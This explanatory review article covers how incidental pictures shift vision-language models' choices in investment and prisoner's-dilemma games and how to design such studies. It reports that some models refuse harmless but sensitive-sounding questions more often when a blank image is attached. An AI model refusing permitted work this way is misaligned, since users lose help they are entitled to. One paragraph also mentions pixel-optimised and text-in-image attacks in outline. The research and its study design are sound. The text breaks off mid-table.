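# How images and other non-text inputs shift the behaviour of multimodal AI models without jailbreaking

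## What does it mean for a picture to shift a model's behaviour, and how can it be tested?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that also takes images. Suppose a user asks one to choose between £5 for certain (answer A) and a ticket with an even chance of winning £12 or nothing (answer B). The user then sends the same words with a photograph of a sunny beach. The photograph is an incidental image, meaning it has no bearing on the decision. If, over many repetitions, the model chooses the ticket 40 per cent of the time without the photograph and 50 per cent of the time with it (invented figures), the photograph has shifted the model's behaviour by ten percentage points.

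Real models show shifts of this size and larger. In *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, Zheng varied the mood of the picture and reported that pleasant pictures raised the share of risky choices in an investment task by 16.8 percentage points. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) varied whether there was a picture, and found that three of four commercial models refused far more harmless but sensitive-sounding questions when a blank white canvas accompanied them.

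A little notation keeps these apart. Write P(a | q) for the probability that the model gives answer a to the text q alone, and P(a | q, v) for the same probability when picture v accompanies the text. With some neutral picture n as a reference, the whole shift splits into two parts:

P(a | q, v) − P(a | q) = [P(a | q, v) − P(a | q, n)] + [P(a | q, n) − P(a | q)]

The first bracket is a content effect, because both conditions include a picture and differ only in what it shows. The second is a presence effect, the change that comes from attaching any picture at all. An experimenter who compares the beach picture only with no picture measures the sum of the two effects, and cannot tell how much of it comes from what the picture shows. The split also depends on which uninformative picture is used as n. Zhang and colleagues found that refusals changed with the colour and pixel count of an empty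 canvas, so one reference picture is too few.

### How a picture reaches the answer

Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, describe the common way of turning a language model into a VLM. The picture first goes through a vision encoder, a network trained on images, which divides it into patches and returns a vector for each: v₁, v₂, and so on. A second and much smaller network, the projection, maps each of these to a vector pᵢ = proj(vᵢ) with the same number of dimensions as the language model's own word vectors. These are the visual tokens. They then take their place in one sequence with the vectors e₁, e₂, … of the written request:

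x = [p₁, …, pₘ, e₁, …, eₖ]

From this point the language model applies the same operations to every position. Each position has a vector, called the residual stream, and each layer adds something to it. Part of what a layer adds comes from attention, which lets a position use information from earlier positions, so the words of the question can take up information from the picture. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. In the lottery example, the shift is a change in the probability of "B" relative to "A". If a model writes out its reasoning first, the picture can influence the answer at many more points, because the model generates every intermediate word in the same way.

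Nothing in this design removes an irrelevant picture. Training may have taught the model to give it little attention, but the picture's tokens stay in the sequence. Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that Zhang and colleagues tested, produces one visual token for each square of 32 by 32 pixels, even if the square is blank. A canvas of 256 by 256 pixels becomes 64 tokens and one of 1,536 by 1,536 becomes 2,304, so a large blank canvas can easily take up more of the input than the question does.

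In *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) sorted the visual tokens of several open models by how much they vary from picture to picture. About 40 per cent hardly vary, and deleting them did not lower the models' scores on standard benchmarks. The remaining 60 per cent or so carry what is particular to the picture, such as objects, colours and legible text. A picture of a beach and a picture of a funeral therefore give the model some tokens that are nearly the same, which could be a physical basis for the presence effect. This is only a possibility. Fan and colleagues scored the models on tasks such as answering questions about images, and tokens that are useless for those tasks might still affect whether a model refuses a request or takes a gamble.

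Krojer and colleagues compare the vector of a visual token, at any layer, with the vectors that words have inside whole sentences, and use the closest matches to describe the token. For example, a patch of a tall building matched the word "stories" in a phrase about a building with many stories. Averaged over 15 models and all the layers they examined, 68 per cent of visual tokens had a match that fitted the picture, as judged by another model that agreed substantially with human annotators. Two older methods, which compare visual tokens with isolated vocabulary items, gave 32 and 24 per cent. Models therefore seem to represent the content of pictures, from early on, in much the same space as the content of sentences. A photograph of a funeral might then affect a model in roughly the way a mention of a funeral does, and an experimenter can test this by replacing the picture with a caption.

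### Ordinary pictures and attack pictures

The pictures considered here are photographs, drawings, generated scenes and blank canvases, with no pixels optimised against the model and no instructions written into them. A large separate literature covers pictures built to attack a model. In one kind of attack, the attacker computes how each pixel influences the output and adjusts the pixels until the model produces what it would otherwise refuse. In another, the attacker writes an instruction into the picture as readable text and relies on the model to follow it.

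The boundary between optimised and ordinary pictures is blurry. An experimenter who tries ten thousand holiday photographs and keeps the five with the greatest effect is also optimising, by selecting pictures instead of adjusting pixels. The result would show that damaging photographs exist, but it would provide little evidence about what a typical photograph does. To test that, the experimenter has to choose the pictures before seeing any of the model's answers, for example by using people's ratings of the pictures.

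### Mood carried over from elsewhere

The idea that an unrelated picture might change a choice comes from research on people. Psychologists commonly place emotions on two axes, valence and arousal. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant a state or stimulus is, and arousal is how calm or exciting it is. Terror and gloom are both unpleasant, but terror is high in arousal and gloom is low.

They also distinguish emotions by their source. If an investor is afraid that a company will collapse, her fear is about the matter she is judging and may well reflect something she knows. If she has just seen a car crash and now puts a lower price on the same shares, her fear is incidental, meaning that it has carried over from another situation and isn't evidence about the company.

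Many experiments since the 1980s report such carry-over, starting with a 1983 study in which Johnson and Tversky found that people's moods influenced how they perceived unrelated risks. In theory, a good mood could either encourage gambling, by making favourable outcomes seem more likely, or discourage it, by giving people something to protect.

*Do emotional carryover effects carry over?* (Masters, Lloyd and Starmer, 2025) tested the claim with 186 students. One group watched a clip about the Great Barrier Reef, a second watched a frightening scene from *The Shining*, and a third watched news footage about BSE, the cattle disease linked to a fatal human illness in the 1990s. After a short writing task, each student worked through a list of 25 rows, choosing in each between a lottery and a guaranteed sum of money that rose with each row. The row where a student switched to the money shows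 how much the lottery was worth to them. The lottery gave a 50% chance of winning £12, as in the example at the start. A second lottery offered the same prize, but the students did not know the odds.

The horror scene raised reported fear by 2.2 points on a scale from 0 to 8, but the students who saw it valued the lottery with known odds at only 16 pence less than the control group did, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.53). The news footage had more effect, lowering the value students placed on the lottery with unknown odds by 59 pence (p = 0.03) and on the lottery with known odds by 48 pence (p = 0.07). Nearly all of this came from the men, whose valuations fell by £1.18 and 91 pence, while the women's hardly changed.

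Masters and colleagues then found that the students who had become more afraid were not the ones who valued the lotteries less. Among men who saw the horror scene, the loss of calm, pleasant feeling accounted for much of the drop in how they valued the lotteries. No emotion the experimenters measured explained the drop after the news footage. The groups were small, and Masters and colleagues call this part of the analysis exploratory. The finding about men and women should also be treated with caution, because the difference between the sexes after the news footage reached the 5 per cent significance level only for lotteries with unknown odds. Two other teams had already cast doubt on the role of fear when they failed to replicate a prominent 2015 study that linked it to risk-taking among finance professionals, though they tested different kinds of participants.

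Some people do seem to carry something over some of the time, but it is unclear what. A VLM that gambles less after a frightening picture may therefore be reproducing what people write about fear and caution rather than how they behave, and what they write is probably more consistent.

### Rated pictures, and whether models can read them

Psychologists who use pictures to vary people's mood usually take them from libraries in which many people have rated every picture. The International Affective Picture System (IAPS), which includes some images from the 1980s, and the Nencki Affective Picture System (NAPS) each hold about a thousand. The Open Affective Standardized Image Set (OASIS) has 900 pictures of people, animals, objects and scenes. Its 822 raters, aged 18 to 74, each judged either valence or arousal on a seven-point scale.

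The newest of the four is the Library of AI-Generated Affective Images (LAI-GAI), which Behnke, Kłoskowski and colleagues (2026) present in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Generate Affective Images*. They had ChatGPT describe strongly emotional pictures from older libraries, gave the descriptions to image generators, fixed faults such as malformed hands, and added scenes of their own. Researchers from the relevant regions checked the versions adapted to other cultures. The library has 847 pictures in twelve emotional categories, and 2,470 people from 58 countries took part in the six rating studies. The generated pictures moved people about as much as the older photographs.

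Behnke and colleagues cite earlier work in which pictures raised positive feeling only from 2.72 to 3.01 on a five-point scale. They also list faults in the older picture libraries that matter for experiments on models. Unpleasant pictures outnumber pleasant ones and are more varied, the technical quality is uneven, and the clothes and objects look dated. An experimenter who takes joyful pictures from one library and sad ones from another varies the sharpness and the decade along with the mood.

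All of this depends on VLMs being able to recognise the mood of a picture, since a model that can't is unlikely to be affected by it. *Visual Affect Analysis* (Nowicki, Marciniak and colleagues, 2026) tested how well seven models could estimate an average person's response to pictures from three of the libraries. *Characterizing Age-Conditioned Affective Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (Ridoy, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 models' ratings of all of OASIS with people's. The table gives the correlation between model and human ratings, as the average over models for the first study and the median for the second. A value of 1 would mean that the model's ratings rise and fall exactly in line with people's.

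| Library | Source | Pictures tested | People rating each picture | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAPS | Nowicki and colleagues | 692 | 60 | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| NAPS | Nowicki and colleagues | 504 | 39–44 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| LAI-GAI | Nowicki and colleagues | 480 | 50–70 | 0.96 | 0.44 |
| OASIS | Ridoy and colleagues | 900 | about 100 | 0.89 | 0.67 |

(LAI-GAI has separate scales for pleasant and unpleasant feeling; the figure is 0.96 on both.)

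The models do well on valence. Even the weakest of the 17 tested on OASIS reached 0.84. They may have seen the published ratings in training, but that probably isn't the whole explanation, because the figures are highest for the newest library.

People agree less about arousal, so no model could match their ratings perfectly. Nowicki and colleagues estimated the limit by correlating one half of the raters with the other, which gave 0.69 on LAI-GAI and 0.85 on IAPS. Gemini 3 Flash, the model with the best overall record, reached 0.39 and 0.58. If an experimenter sorts pictures into calm and exciting by human ratings, the contrast may therefore be rather different for the model, so it would be better to collect the model's own ratings first.

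All 17 models that Ridoy and colleagues tested also exaggerated the differences between pictures. A one-point gap between two pictures in the human valence ratings became a gap of 1.04 to 1.39 points, depending on the model. Providers' content filters stopped Gemini 2.5 Flash from rating 88 pictures and GPT-4.1 from rating 34, though three newer commercial models rated every picture. The blocked pictures were probably among the more intense ones, so the unpleasant pictures that reach an older model may be milder on average than the full set.

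A correct rating shows only that the information is available to the model. Ridoy and colleagues treat the ratings as judgements given on instruction, not as evidence that the model feels anything. The ratings are not evidence of a change in behaviour either, because a model may correctly rate a picture as sad and still make the same choice it would have made without the picture.

### The comparisons a study needs

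If the model in the earlier beach and lottery example gambles more with the photograph than without it, the attachment had some effect. There are many possible causes, including the photograph's pleasant mood, its association with holidays and spending, the longer input and the mere presence of a picture.

A blank image controls for the last of these. Comparing a blank image with no image measures the presence effect, and comparing the beach with a blank image measures a difference that excludes it. Zhang and colleagues sent the same blank file with every request and compared each request with and without it. Because the file never changed, it carried no information about any particular request. They also tried a line drawing to check whether the result was specific to blank canvases. To test whether length explained the result, they padded the text with a neutral sentence, repeated up to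 110 times, until it took up about as many tokens as the canvas. On the model they used for this test, the canvas raised refusals but the padding did not.

Comparing a beach photo with a blank canvas still mixes the effect of mood with those of subject, colour and detail. The experimenter also needs a neutral image matched for content, such as the same stretch of beach on a grey day, at the same size and with as many people in it. Without such matching, a pleasant set full of trophies and an unpleasant set full of wrecked cars could change risk-taking because trophies suggest winning and wrecks suggest losing, regardless of mood. Matching can never be complete, because much of the mood lies in the content, but image generators make it easier. Behnke and colleagues produced versions of a scene that differed in the sex or age of the people and kept the rest as similar as they could. The same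 technique could change the weather or a person's expression.

The design should also include a set of unpleasant pictures. If pleasant and unpleasant pictures both make the model gamble more than their neutral matches do, arousal or vividness is a better explanation than valence.

To test whether an effect depends on the picture itself, the experimenter can replace it with a caption, such as "The photograph shows a sandy beach in bright sunshine". If the caption shifts choices as much as the photograph did, the information in the words was enough to produce the effect. If it does not, something the words left out must matter, perhaps the colours or the visual tokens themselves. Captions do not separate mood from information, since a sentence about a funeral is also sad. They also need their own baseline, a neutral caption of similar length, because adding any sentence could itself affect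 the model's choices.

None of these conditions rules out the possibility that the shift could be a reasonable response to an odd message. A person who received a beach photograph with a question about money might conclude that the sender was on holiday and willing to take risks, and the model may draw a similar inference. Researchers can address this by telling the model that the picture is a placeholder with no bearing on the request. Zhang and colleagues did this, but they also found that, on one model, a system message (a standing instruction placed before the user's request) that only asked for a response to the text raised refusals by ten points with no image attached. Researchers should therefore compare an instruction to ignore the picture with an instruction of similar form that mentions no picture.

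Timing is a smaller concern, but it can invalidate all of the tests above. Commercial models do not always give the same answer twice, even with the sampling temperature set to zero, and their behaviour may change from week to week. Zhang and colleagues therefore collected both sides of every comparison in a single run.

### How many pictures a result rests on

Asking a model the same question again takes little effort, but finding another suitable picture takes work, so researchers may be tempted to use a few pictures many times. This problem can arise in any experiment that uses a set of pictures, such as the one in *The Effects of Visual Priming on Cooperative Behavior in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which uses images to influence how models play a prisoner's dilemma (a game where each player gains by betraying the other, but both lose if both do so).

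In a hypothetical study, an experimenter shows a model 15 pleasant and 15 unpleasant pictures, each 200 times together with the lottery, and collects 6,000 answers. The model takes the gamble in 55 per cent of the runs with pleasant pictures and 45 per cent of those with unpleasant ones.

If all 6,000 answers were independent, the standard error of the ten-point gap would be √(2 × 0.55 × 0.45 / 3,000), or about 1.3 points. The gap would be nearly eight times its standard error, which is too large to attribute to chance.

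Answers to the same picture are correlated, because each picture has its own effect. One pleasant picture may lead the model to gamble 75 per cent of the time and another 40 per cent, for reasons unrelated to pleasantness. Suppose the true rates within each set have a standard deviation of 15 points. The measured rate for a single picture then has a variance of 0.15² = 0.0225 from differences between pictures, plus about 0.225 / 200 = 0.0011 from chance in the 200 answers. With 15 pictures on each side, the standard error of the gap is √(2 × 0.0236 / 15), or about 5.6 points. The gap is now 1.8 times its standard error, which gives a p-value of about 0.09. The 95 per cent interval runs from roughly −1.5 to 21.5 points, so the data that looked conclusive are compatible with mood having no effect.

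Repeating each picture more times hardly helps. Even with a million answers per picture, the standard error would fall only from 5.6 to 5.5 points, because repetition makes the estimates for these thirty pictures more exact but gives no information about other pictures. If the experimenter had used 120 pictures and shown each 50 times, for the same total of 6,000 answers, the standard error would have been 3.0 points, less than a third of the gap. Testing more models on the same thirty pictures does not add pictures either. The simplest valid analysis computes one rate per picture and compares the thirty rates. A statistical model with a separate term for each picture is a more flexible way to do the same thing.

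The unit to count depends on what the claim is about. Zhang and colleagues used one blank canvas with a hundred different requests, so their unit is the request. Their result extends to other requests of the same kind but not in the same way to other pictures, and they note that they have not tested natural photographs.

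## Does the mood of an unrelated picture change how much risk a model takes?

Zheng's working paper of May 2026 tests this on eight OpenAI models: the full, mini and nano versions of GPT-5.4 and GPT-4.1, and the full and mini versions of GPT-4o. Each model plays an investment game, adapted from one that Kuhnen and Knutson used with people in 2011, and sees a picture before every decision. The game has a calculable best move at every point, so an experimenter can check separately whether a picture changes a model's statements about the investment and whether it changes the model's choices.

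### The investment game

A game lasts six trials. In each trial the model chooses between a bond, which always pays $3, and a stock, which pays either $10 or −$10. The stock is equally likely to be good or bad and stays that way for the whole game, but the model is not told which it is. A good stock has a 75 per cent chance of paying $10 in each trial, and a bad one has a 25 per cent chance.

Each trial has four steps:

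1. The model sees a picture and describes the past events or memories it brings to mind.
2. A separate, text-only question asks for a choice, and the model has to answer with the single word "stock" or "bond".
3. The model learns what the stock paid, whichever option it chose.
4. It states the probability that the stock is good and rates its confidence in that estimate from 1 to 10.

The instructions say the pictures are unrelated to the investment. The conversation stays in the model's input for all six trials of a game, and the next game starts with an empty conversation. Each model played 100 games, which makes 4,800 decisions in total.

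Zheng collected 691 pictures from Google Images, using search terms that combined emotions with topics such as financial markets, sport, terrorism and weather. Ten volunteers rated the pleasantness of each picture from −2 to 2. The neutral pictures show objects such as chairs and lamps, usually on a white background.

To find the best move, suppose the stock has paid $10 in k of the n trials so far. A good stock produces any particular record of this kind with probability 0.75ᵏ × 0.25ⁿ⁻ᵏ, and a bad one with probability 0.25ᵏ × 0.75ⁿ⁻ᵏ. Both kinds were equally likely at the start, so Bayes' rule gives the probability p that the stock is good as

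p = 0.75ᵏ × 0.25ⁿ⁻ᵏ / (0.75ᵏ × 0.25ⁿ⁻ᵏ + 0.25ᵏ × 0.75ⁿ⁻ᵏ) = 1 / (1 + 3ⁿ⁻²ᵏ)

The exponent n − 2k is the number of low payoffs minus the number of high ones, so only the difference between the two counts matters. The chance of a high payoff in the next trial is 0.75p + 0.25(1 − p), or 0.25 + 0.5p. The stock's expected payoff in dollars is therefore

10 × (0.25 + 0.5p) − 10 × (0.75 − 0.5p) = 10p − 5

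This is more than the bond's $3 only if p is above 80 per cent.

| High payoffs minus low payoffs | Probability that the stock is good | Expected payoff of the stock | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 25% | −$2.50 | Bond |
| 0 | 50% | $0 | Bond |
| 1 | 75% | $2.50 | Bond |
| 2 | 90% | $4.00 | Stock |
| 3 | 96% | $4.64 | Stock |

After a single high payoff the stock is probably good, but the bond is still the better choice. Buying the stock wouldn't teach the model more about it, because the model sees the stock's payoff whichever asset it chooses. The models chose the stock in 46 per cent of trials, whereas a player who maximised expected earnings would choose it in about 21 per cent, averaged over many games, and never in the first two trials.

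### What the pictures changed

Zheng sorted the pictures into ten groups by pleasantness and found that each step up raised the share of stock choices by 1.68 percentage points. The headline figure of 16.8 points is ten times this increase. There are only nine steps between the first group and the tenth, so 15.1 points would be a better estimate of the difference between them. In the raw data, the share rises from just under 40 per cent after the most unpleasant pictures to about 52 per cent after the most pleasant.

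Compared with neutral pictures, pleasant ones raised stock choice by about 5 points and unpleasant ones lowered it by about 6. Because these effects run in opposite directions, arousal is an unlikely explanation. Mood is harder to separate from content. One of the pleasant pictures, for example, shows a joyful man in front of a pile of money, and the money might encourage investment even if his joy had no effect on the model.

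The results by topic give a little evidence about whether mood itself causes the effect. The slope was 2.2 points per step for pictures of financial markets, 1.9 for sport and 3.1 for terrorism, where the pleasant pictures show rescues. (Zheng names financial markets as the strongest topic, but the slope for terrorism is steeper in the table, though it is based on only 332 decisions.) In all three topics, pleasant pictures tend to show things turning out well for someone, so a model could be responding to an association with success. Weather pictures are less likely to carry that association, and they had the weakest effect, 0.7 points per step, which is not significant at the 5 per cent level. But the slope was 1.8 for the mixed category of all other pictures, so success is probably not the whole explanation.

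The result does not depend on a few pictures. Each picture appeared about seven times on average, the standard errors account for differences between pictures, and the effect remained when Zheng first averaged the decisions for each picture. Treating the eight models as the units of analysis instead lowers the t-statistic from about 7 to about 3, which is still significant. Lowering the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.5 or 0 did not change the main results.

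The average of 16.8 points combines a large effect in five older models with little or no effect in three newer ones. The slope was 2.44 points per step in the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models but only 0.31 in the GPT-5.4 models. Scaled up in the same way as the average, these slopes give effects of 24 and 3 points. Zheng treats the 3 points as a weaker form of the same effect, but there may be no effect in the newer models. A rough calculation from the published t-statistics, which treats the two groups of models as independent, gives a standard error of about 3.4 points.

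Two smaller replications used Anthropic's Claude-3-Haiku and Google's Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite. Both models chose the stock more often after more pleasant pictures, and the Gemini model chose it more often overall. Each model played only 50 games, so the estimates are imprecise. Both are also small, older models, so the results do not show whether the effect persists in recent models from other companies.

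### Why older models might be easier to move

Zheng suggests that models with stronger reasoning are better at turning a belief into the right action. To support this, he repeated an experiment by the economist Ryan Oprea (2024) in which people value a set of 100 boxes, for example 90 that contain $25 and 10 that are empty. In one version, the player receives the contents of a random box. In the other, the player is certain to receive the average of all the boxes, which is $22.50 in this example. GPT-4o misjudged the value of both in much the same way, overvaluing small chances of a gain and undervaluing large ones. The reasoning model o1 came close to the correct value in both. Since the second version involves no risk, some of what looked like GPT-4o's attitude to risk was trouble with the arithmetic.

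The investment game has the same weakness. A model has to compare 10p − 5 with 3 and answer in one word, with no room to write out the calculation. If it can't do this reliably, something else must determine its choice, and that could be a cheerful or gloomy passage earlier in the conversation.

Evidence from a different task fits this account. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) offered nine models choices between a sure amount and an even gamble, with no pictures. GPT-5.2, GPT-5-nano and three others took the gamble in at least 94 per cent of cases where it was worth more on average than the sure amount, and in at most 10 per cent of cases where it was worth less. GPT-4o-mini, one of the models in Zheng's experiment, took it in 54 per cent of the cases where it was worth less. When a model's choices hardly depend on expected value, something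 irrelevant can more easily affect them.

The confidence ratings also fit this explanation. When a model's confidence was in the lowest quarter, each step up in pleasantness raised stock choice by 3.0 points, compared with 1.1 points the rest of the time. But older models may also be the less confident ones, so this is not an independent test. GPT-5.4 also differs from its predecessors in much more than reasoning. A more direct test would compare the choices one model makes in a single word with those it makes after a written calculation.

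### Does the model know better than it chooses?

The pictures changed the models' choices but barely changed their stated probabilities, which rose by 0.3 points over ten steps of pleasantness and were on average within a point of the correct value. For the same stated probability, the models chose the stock more often after a pleasant picture than after an unpleasant one, mostly when the probability was neither very high nor very low. Zheng concludes that the pictures change how a model acts on its beliefs rather than the beliefs themselves.

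The order of the steps makes this less certain. Zheng compares each choice with the probability the model stated at the end of the previous trial, before it saw the new picture. The model states its next probability after seeing a new payoff, which is strong evidence about the stock. If a pleasant picture briefly made the stock look better, neither statement would record it.

To address this, Zheng ran a version in which the model states the probability straight after describing its memories and then makes its choice. When the question came this early, the pictures shifted the stated probabilities too, by 3.8 points over ten steps, with a t-statistic of about 7. This may be an underestimate, because the regression holds the model's later choice constant.

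The shift in belief still looks too small to explain the shift in choices, though the gap seems narrower than it did with the original order of questions. In the main experiment, one extra point of stated probability went with about one extra point in how often the model chose the stock. At that rate, a 3.8-point rise in stated probability would account for less than a quarter of the 16.8-point effect.

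The gap may arise partly because the instructions present the two questions differently. The model is offered hypothetical pay both for accurate estimates and for what its chosen assets earn. But the instructions state that the probability has an objectively correct value, and they do not describe either choice as correct. A model may therefore treat the estimate as a calculation and the choice as a matter of preference, so mood could change the choice without making it wrong.

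When Zheng removed the pictures and the memory task, the models' choices still differed greatly from what their stated probabilities implied, so pictures do not explain the whole gap between belief and choice. The gap also remained when the assets were called "Asset 1" and "Asset 2", so it was not due to a preference for the word "stock". A preference for risk could explain this part of the gap. The 80 per cent threshold assumes that only the average payoff matters, but a player who enjoys risk can choose the stock at 60 per cent without contradiction. A preference for risk cannot explain why the choice would depend on the last picture, so the slope is better evidence about the effect of pictures than the size of the gap.

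The gap also remained large when Zheng told the models to base the decision only on the probability they had stated. However, the instruction leaves out the threshold. A model could follow it by buying the stock whenever it was more likely good than bad, and would still choose wrongly at 75 per cent. To test whether a model can act on its belief, the experimenter would also have to tell it to choose the stock only above 80 per cent.

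Marks and Vollberg found a similar gap between what models report and what they choose. When they asked models to rate how good or bad individual wins and losses would feel, the models usually rated gains more intensely than equal losses. Gemini 3 Flash put large wins at the very top of the scale but large losses only about halfway to the bottom. If these ratings guided decisions, the models should have favoured gambles. In their actual choices, however, the asymmetry largely disappeared, and the ratings did not reliably predict the choices better than the amounts of money did. They did not try to induce a mood in the models, so their results bear only on how well a model's reports predict its behaviour.

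### Does the mood travel through the model's own words?

The model writes a paragraph about its memories before every choice. In one of Zheng's examples, a picture of Michael Jordan and LeBron James in tears led a model to write about the Los Angeles Lakers losing a championship to the Boston Celtics, and the model then chose the bond. That paragraph was in the conversation when the model was asked about the investment. The picture could have influenced the choice indirectly, by changing what the model wrote, or directly, through its visual tokens. Zheng describes the choice as not directly exposed to the picture, but also lists the pictures among the things that stay in the conversation, so direct influence may have been possible.

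Zheng favours the indirect route, in which the picture affects the choice through the written recollection. He used software to score how positive each recollection was. When this score is included in the regression, he reports, the direct relation between the picture's pleasantness and the choice is no longer statistically significant.

This is weaker than it sounds. A pleasant picture nearly always produces a pleasant recollection, so the two measures are closely correlated and a regression can't easily separate their effects. An effect can also lose significance without being zero. And Zheng did not assign recollections to the models at random, so whatever made a model write a happier paragraph on one occasion may also have made it more willing to gamble.

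The second test is better because it compares different recollections of the same picture. A one-point increase in the sentiment score went with a 4.0 percentage point increase in stock choice, so something other than the picture's fixed content must be involved. Nearly all of this association came from the pleasant pictures. For unpleasant ones, the estimate was 1.6 percentage points and could easily have been due to chance.

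By a rough estimate from these figures, a little over half of the effect passes through the words. Each step of pleasantness raised the sentiment score by about 0.23, and multiplying this by 4.0 gives 0.9 of the total 1.68 percentage points per step. The true share could be higher, because a crude sentiment score makes the link between words and choices look weaker than it is. It could also be lower, because the comparison controls for the model's earnings and its last answers but not for the mood of its earlier recollections, which are still in the conversation and could affect both what it writes and what it chooses.

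To settle the matter, experimenters would have to randomise the words the model sees before it chooses. After the model has described a happy picture, they could replace its description with a neutral or gloomy one before asking for the choice. If the effect disappeared, the words would be responsible. A second group of trials could leave out the memory task and attach the picture to the choice itself, to show the picture's effect alone.

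The second condition also matters for ordinary use, because someone who attaches a holiday photograph to a question about savings does not usually ask the model to reminisce about it first. Zheng's study did not test a picture without the memory task, so the 16.8 points measure the combined effect of a picture and a paragraph of associations. A picture alone could well have a smaller effect.

### Training on cheerful and gloomy text

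Zheng also tried changing the model instead of the conversation. He fine-tuned four copies of GPT-4o-mini (continued their training), each on a different set of fictional texts. For the first two sets, he collected financial news from 2023 with extreme sentiment scores and had a GPT model write a fictional item to match each one, which gave 5,287 pieces of good news and 4,713 of bad. In the same way, he used Yelp reviews to make a set of about 4,000 fictional restaurant reviews full of praise and another of 4,000 full of complaints.

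All four copies played the investment game. OpenAI did not allow images with these fine-tuned models, so a short text replaced the picture. The text was an unseen news item for the copies trained on news and an unseen review for those trained on reviews.

The copy trained on good news chose the stock in 59 per cent of trials, and the copy trained on bad news in 34 per cent. For the copies trained on positive and negative restaurant reviews, the figures were 51 and 42 per cent. The gap for news is not very surprising, since training a model to write about rising profits might also lead it to predict that stocks will do well. The gap for reviews is smaller but more surprising, because praise for a restaurant has no bearing on investments.

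The differences also appeared in tasks with no text to set the mood. When each copy was asked about its attitude to risk 100 times, the one trained on praise described itself as risk-loving 92 times and the one trained on complaints did so 23 times. The same copies differed by only nine points in the investment game, so self-descriptions are a poor guide to how much behaviour has changed. In a betting task, the copy trained on good news staked about twice as much as the one trained on bad news (6.92 against 3.45), and the copy trained on praise staked about 50% more than the one trained on complaints (4.87 against 3.34).

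Zheng then asked the copies whether real headlines from 2024 were good or bad for a company's share price, and scored each answer from −1 (bad) to 1 (good). The two trained on financial news averaged 0.20 and −0.41 on the same headlines. The two trained on reviews averaged −0.08 and −0.33.

It is unclear which copies changed, because there was no untrained copy or copy trained on neutral text to compare them with. Praise may have made the model bolder, or complaints may have made it more cautious. The results are also only loosely related to pictures, because fine-tuning permanently changes the model's weights, while a picture only adds to the input for one conversation. They make it more plausible that a general tone can spread from one subject to an unrelated one, but they do not show that a picture works in the same way.

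### Emotion from text and from steering

The texts that replaced the pictures provide a separate test of mood and risk. Zheng's regression estimates that the model chose stocks more often after a positive text than after a negative one, by 20 points in the copies trained on negative material and 41 points in those trained on positive material. These estimates are probably too high. The regression holds the model's previous choice constant, although the text's tone had already influenced that choice. It also puts the average effect of training at about 25 points, when the raw shares differ by only 17. Reducing the effect of the texts in the same proportion gives an average of about 20 points.

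The nearest comparison with pictures is the difference between pleasant and unpleasant ones, which was about 11 points across all eight models and presumably more in the older ones. Text therefore seems to affect risk-taking at least as much as pictures do, but the two experiments also differed in other ways. In the text experiment, half the texts were about finance, and all the models were versions of GPT-4o-mini that had just been through training that may have made them more sensitive to tone.

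A short expression of emotion has much less effect on questions with a correct answer. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) put a sentence expressing one of six emotions before questions on mathematics, medicine, reading and everyday reasoning. The three open models they tested were usually about as accurate with the sentence as without it. On medical questions, changing "afraid" to "extremely afraid" made little further difference, and sentences written by people had broadly similar effects to those written by a model. The results varied more on questions about social situations.

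This resembles the contrast between stated probabilities and choices in the investment game. Mood seems to influence a model less when a question has a correct answer than when the answer depends more on judgement or preference. The parallel is only suggestive, because Zhao and colleagues attributed the emotion to the user and measured accuracy, while Zheng had the model write about its own supposed memories and measured its choices. Nobody has yet compared the two kinds of question with the same models and emotional material.

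Other researchers induce emotion by steering, which means adding a direction associated with an emotion to the model's activations while it runs. In *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*, Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) steered small models playing games such as the prisoner's dilemma, bargaining and sealed-bid auctions. Steering changed the models' choices, but inconsistently. Some models responded weakly, and others shifted in the opposite direction to what research on people would predict. The models in Zheng's experiments, by contrast, mostly shifted in the same direction, though all but two of them came from one company. Choices in these games also depend largely on what other players will do, so a model may choose differently without becoming more or less willing to take risks.

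## Do pictures of kindness or selfishness change whether a model cooperates?

In the investment game, a model's choice affected only its own earnings. Kenneth Ong's experiment, in *The Effects of Visual Priming on Cooperative Behavior in Vision-Language Models*, adds a second player, and the pictures show people treating others well or badly. The game is the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which the same two players face a prisoner's dilemma again and again. In each round both choose C or D, and they lose money as follows:

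| | Other player chooses C | Other player chooses D |
|---|---|---|
| **Model chooses C** | Each loses $1 | Model loses $5, other player loses nothing |
| **Model chooses D** | Model loses nothing, other player loses $5 | Each loses $3 |

In any single round, the model loses less by choosing D. If the other player chooses C, the model loses nothing instead of $1, and if the other player chooses D, it loses $3 instead of $5. But if both choose D, each loses $3, whereas if both choose C, each loses only $1. C is therefore the cooperative choice, and D is defection.

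When the game is repeated, the other player can retaliate. Suppose the opponent plays tit for tat, which means it cooperates first and then copies the model's previous move. A model that always defects loses nothing in the first round and $3 in every later one, while a model that always cooperates loses $1 each round. After two rounds, the defector has lost $3 and the cooperator $2. Either opening move can be sensible, depending on the opponent's likely strategy, so this game has no single correct answer, unlike the investment game with its 80 per cent threshold.

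The prompt in Ong's study described a repeated game and included a summary of earlier rounds, but the summary always read "No prior rounds". The 200 rounds the paper counts were therefore 200 separate first moves, and no opponent ever replied.

In *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models*, Ong (2026) found that GPT-4o and Mistral-Nemo never chose "defect" when the prompt named the game, even after Ong swapped the payoffs so that "defect" became the cooperative move. With the neutral labels X and Y, both models mostly followed the payoffs. The prompt in the picture experiment therefore describes a "competition" and mentions neither prisoners nor cooperation. It still uses C and D, the usual textbook abbreviations for "cooperate" and "defect", so the models may have recognised the game.

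### What kind and selfish pictures did

Ong used three image generators to make 30 pictures of kind, helpful people and 30 of selfish, aggressive ones. Each of six models made 200 first moves with each picture and 200 with no picture, answering with a single letter. The table shows how many of the 200 moves were defections for five of the models, averaged over the pictures in each set.

| Model | No picture | Kind pictures | Selfish pictures |
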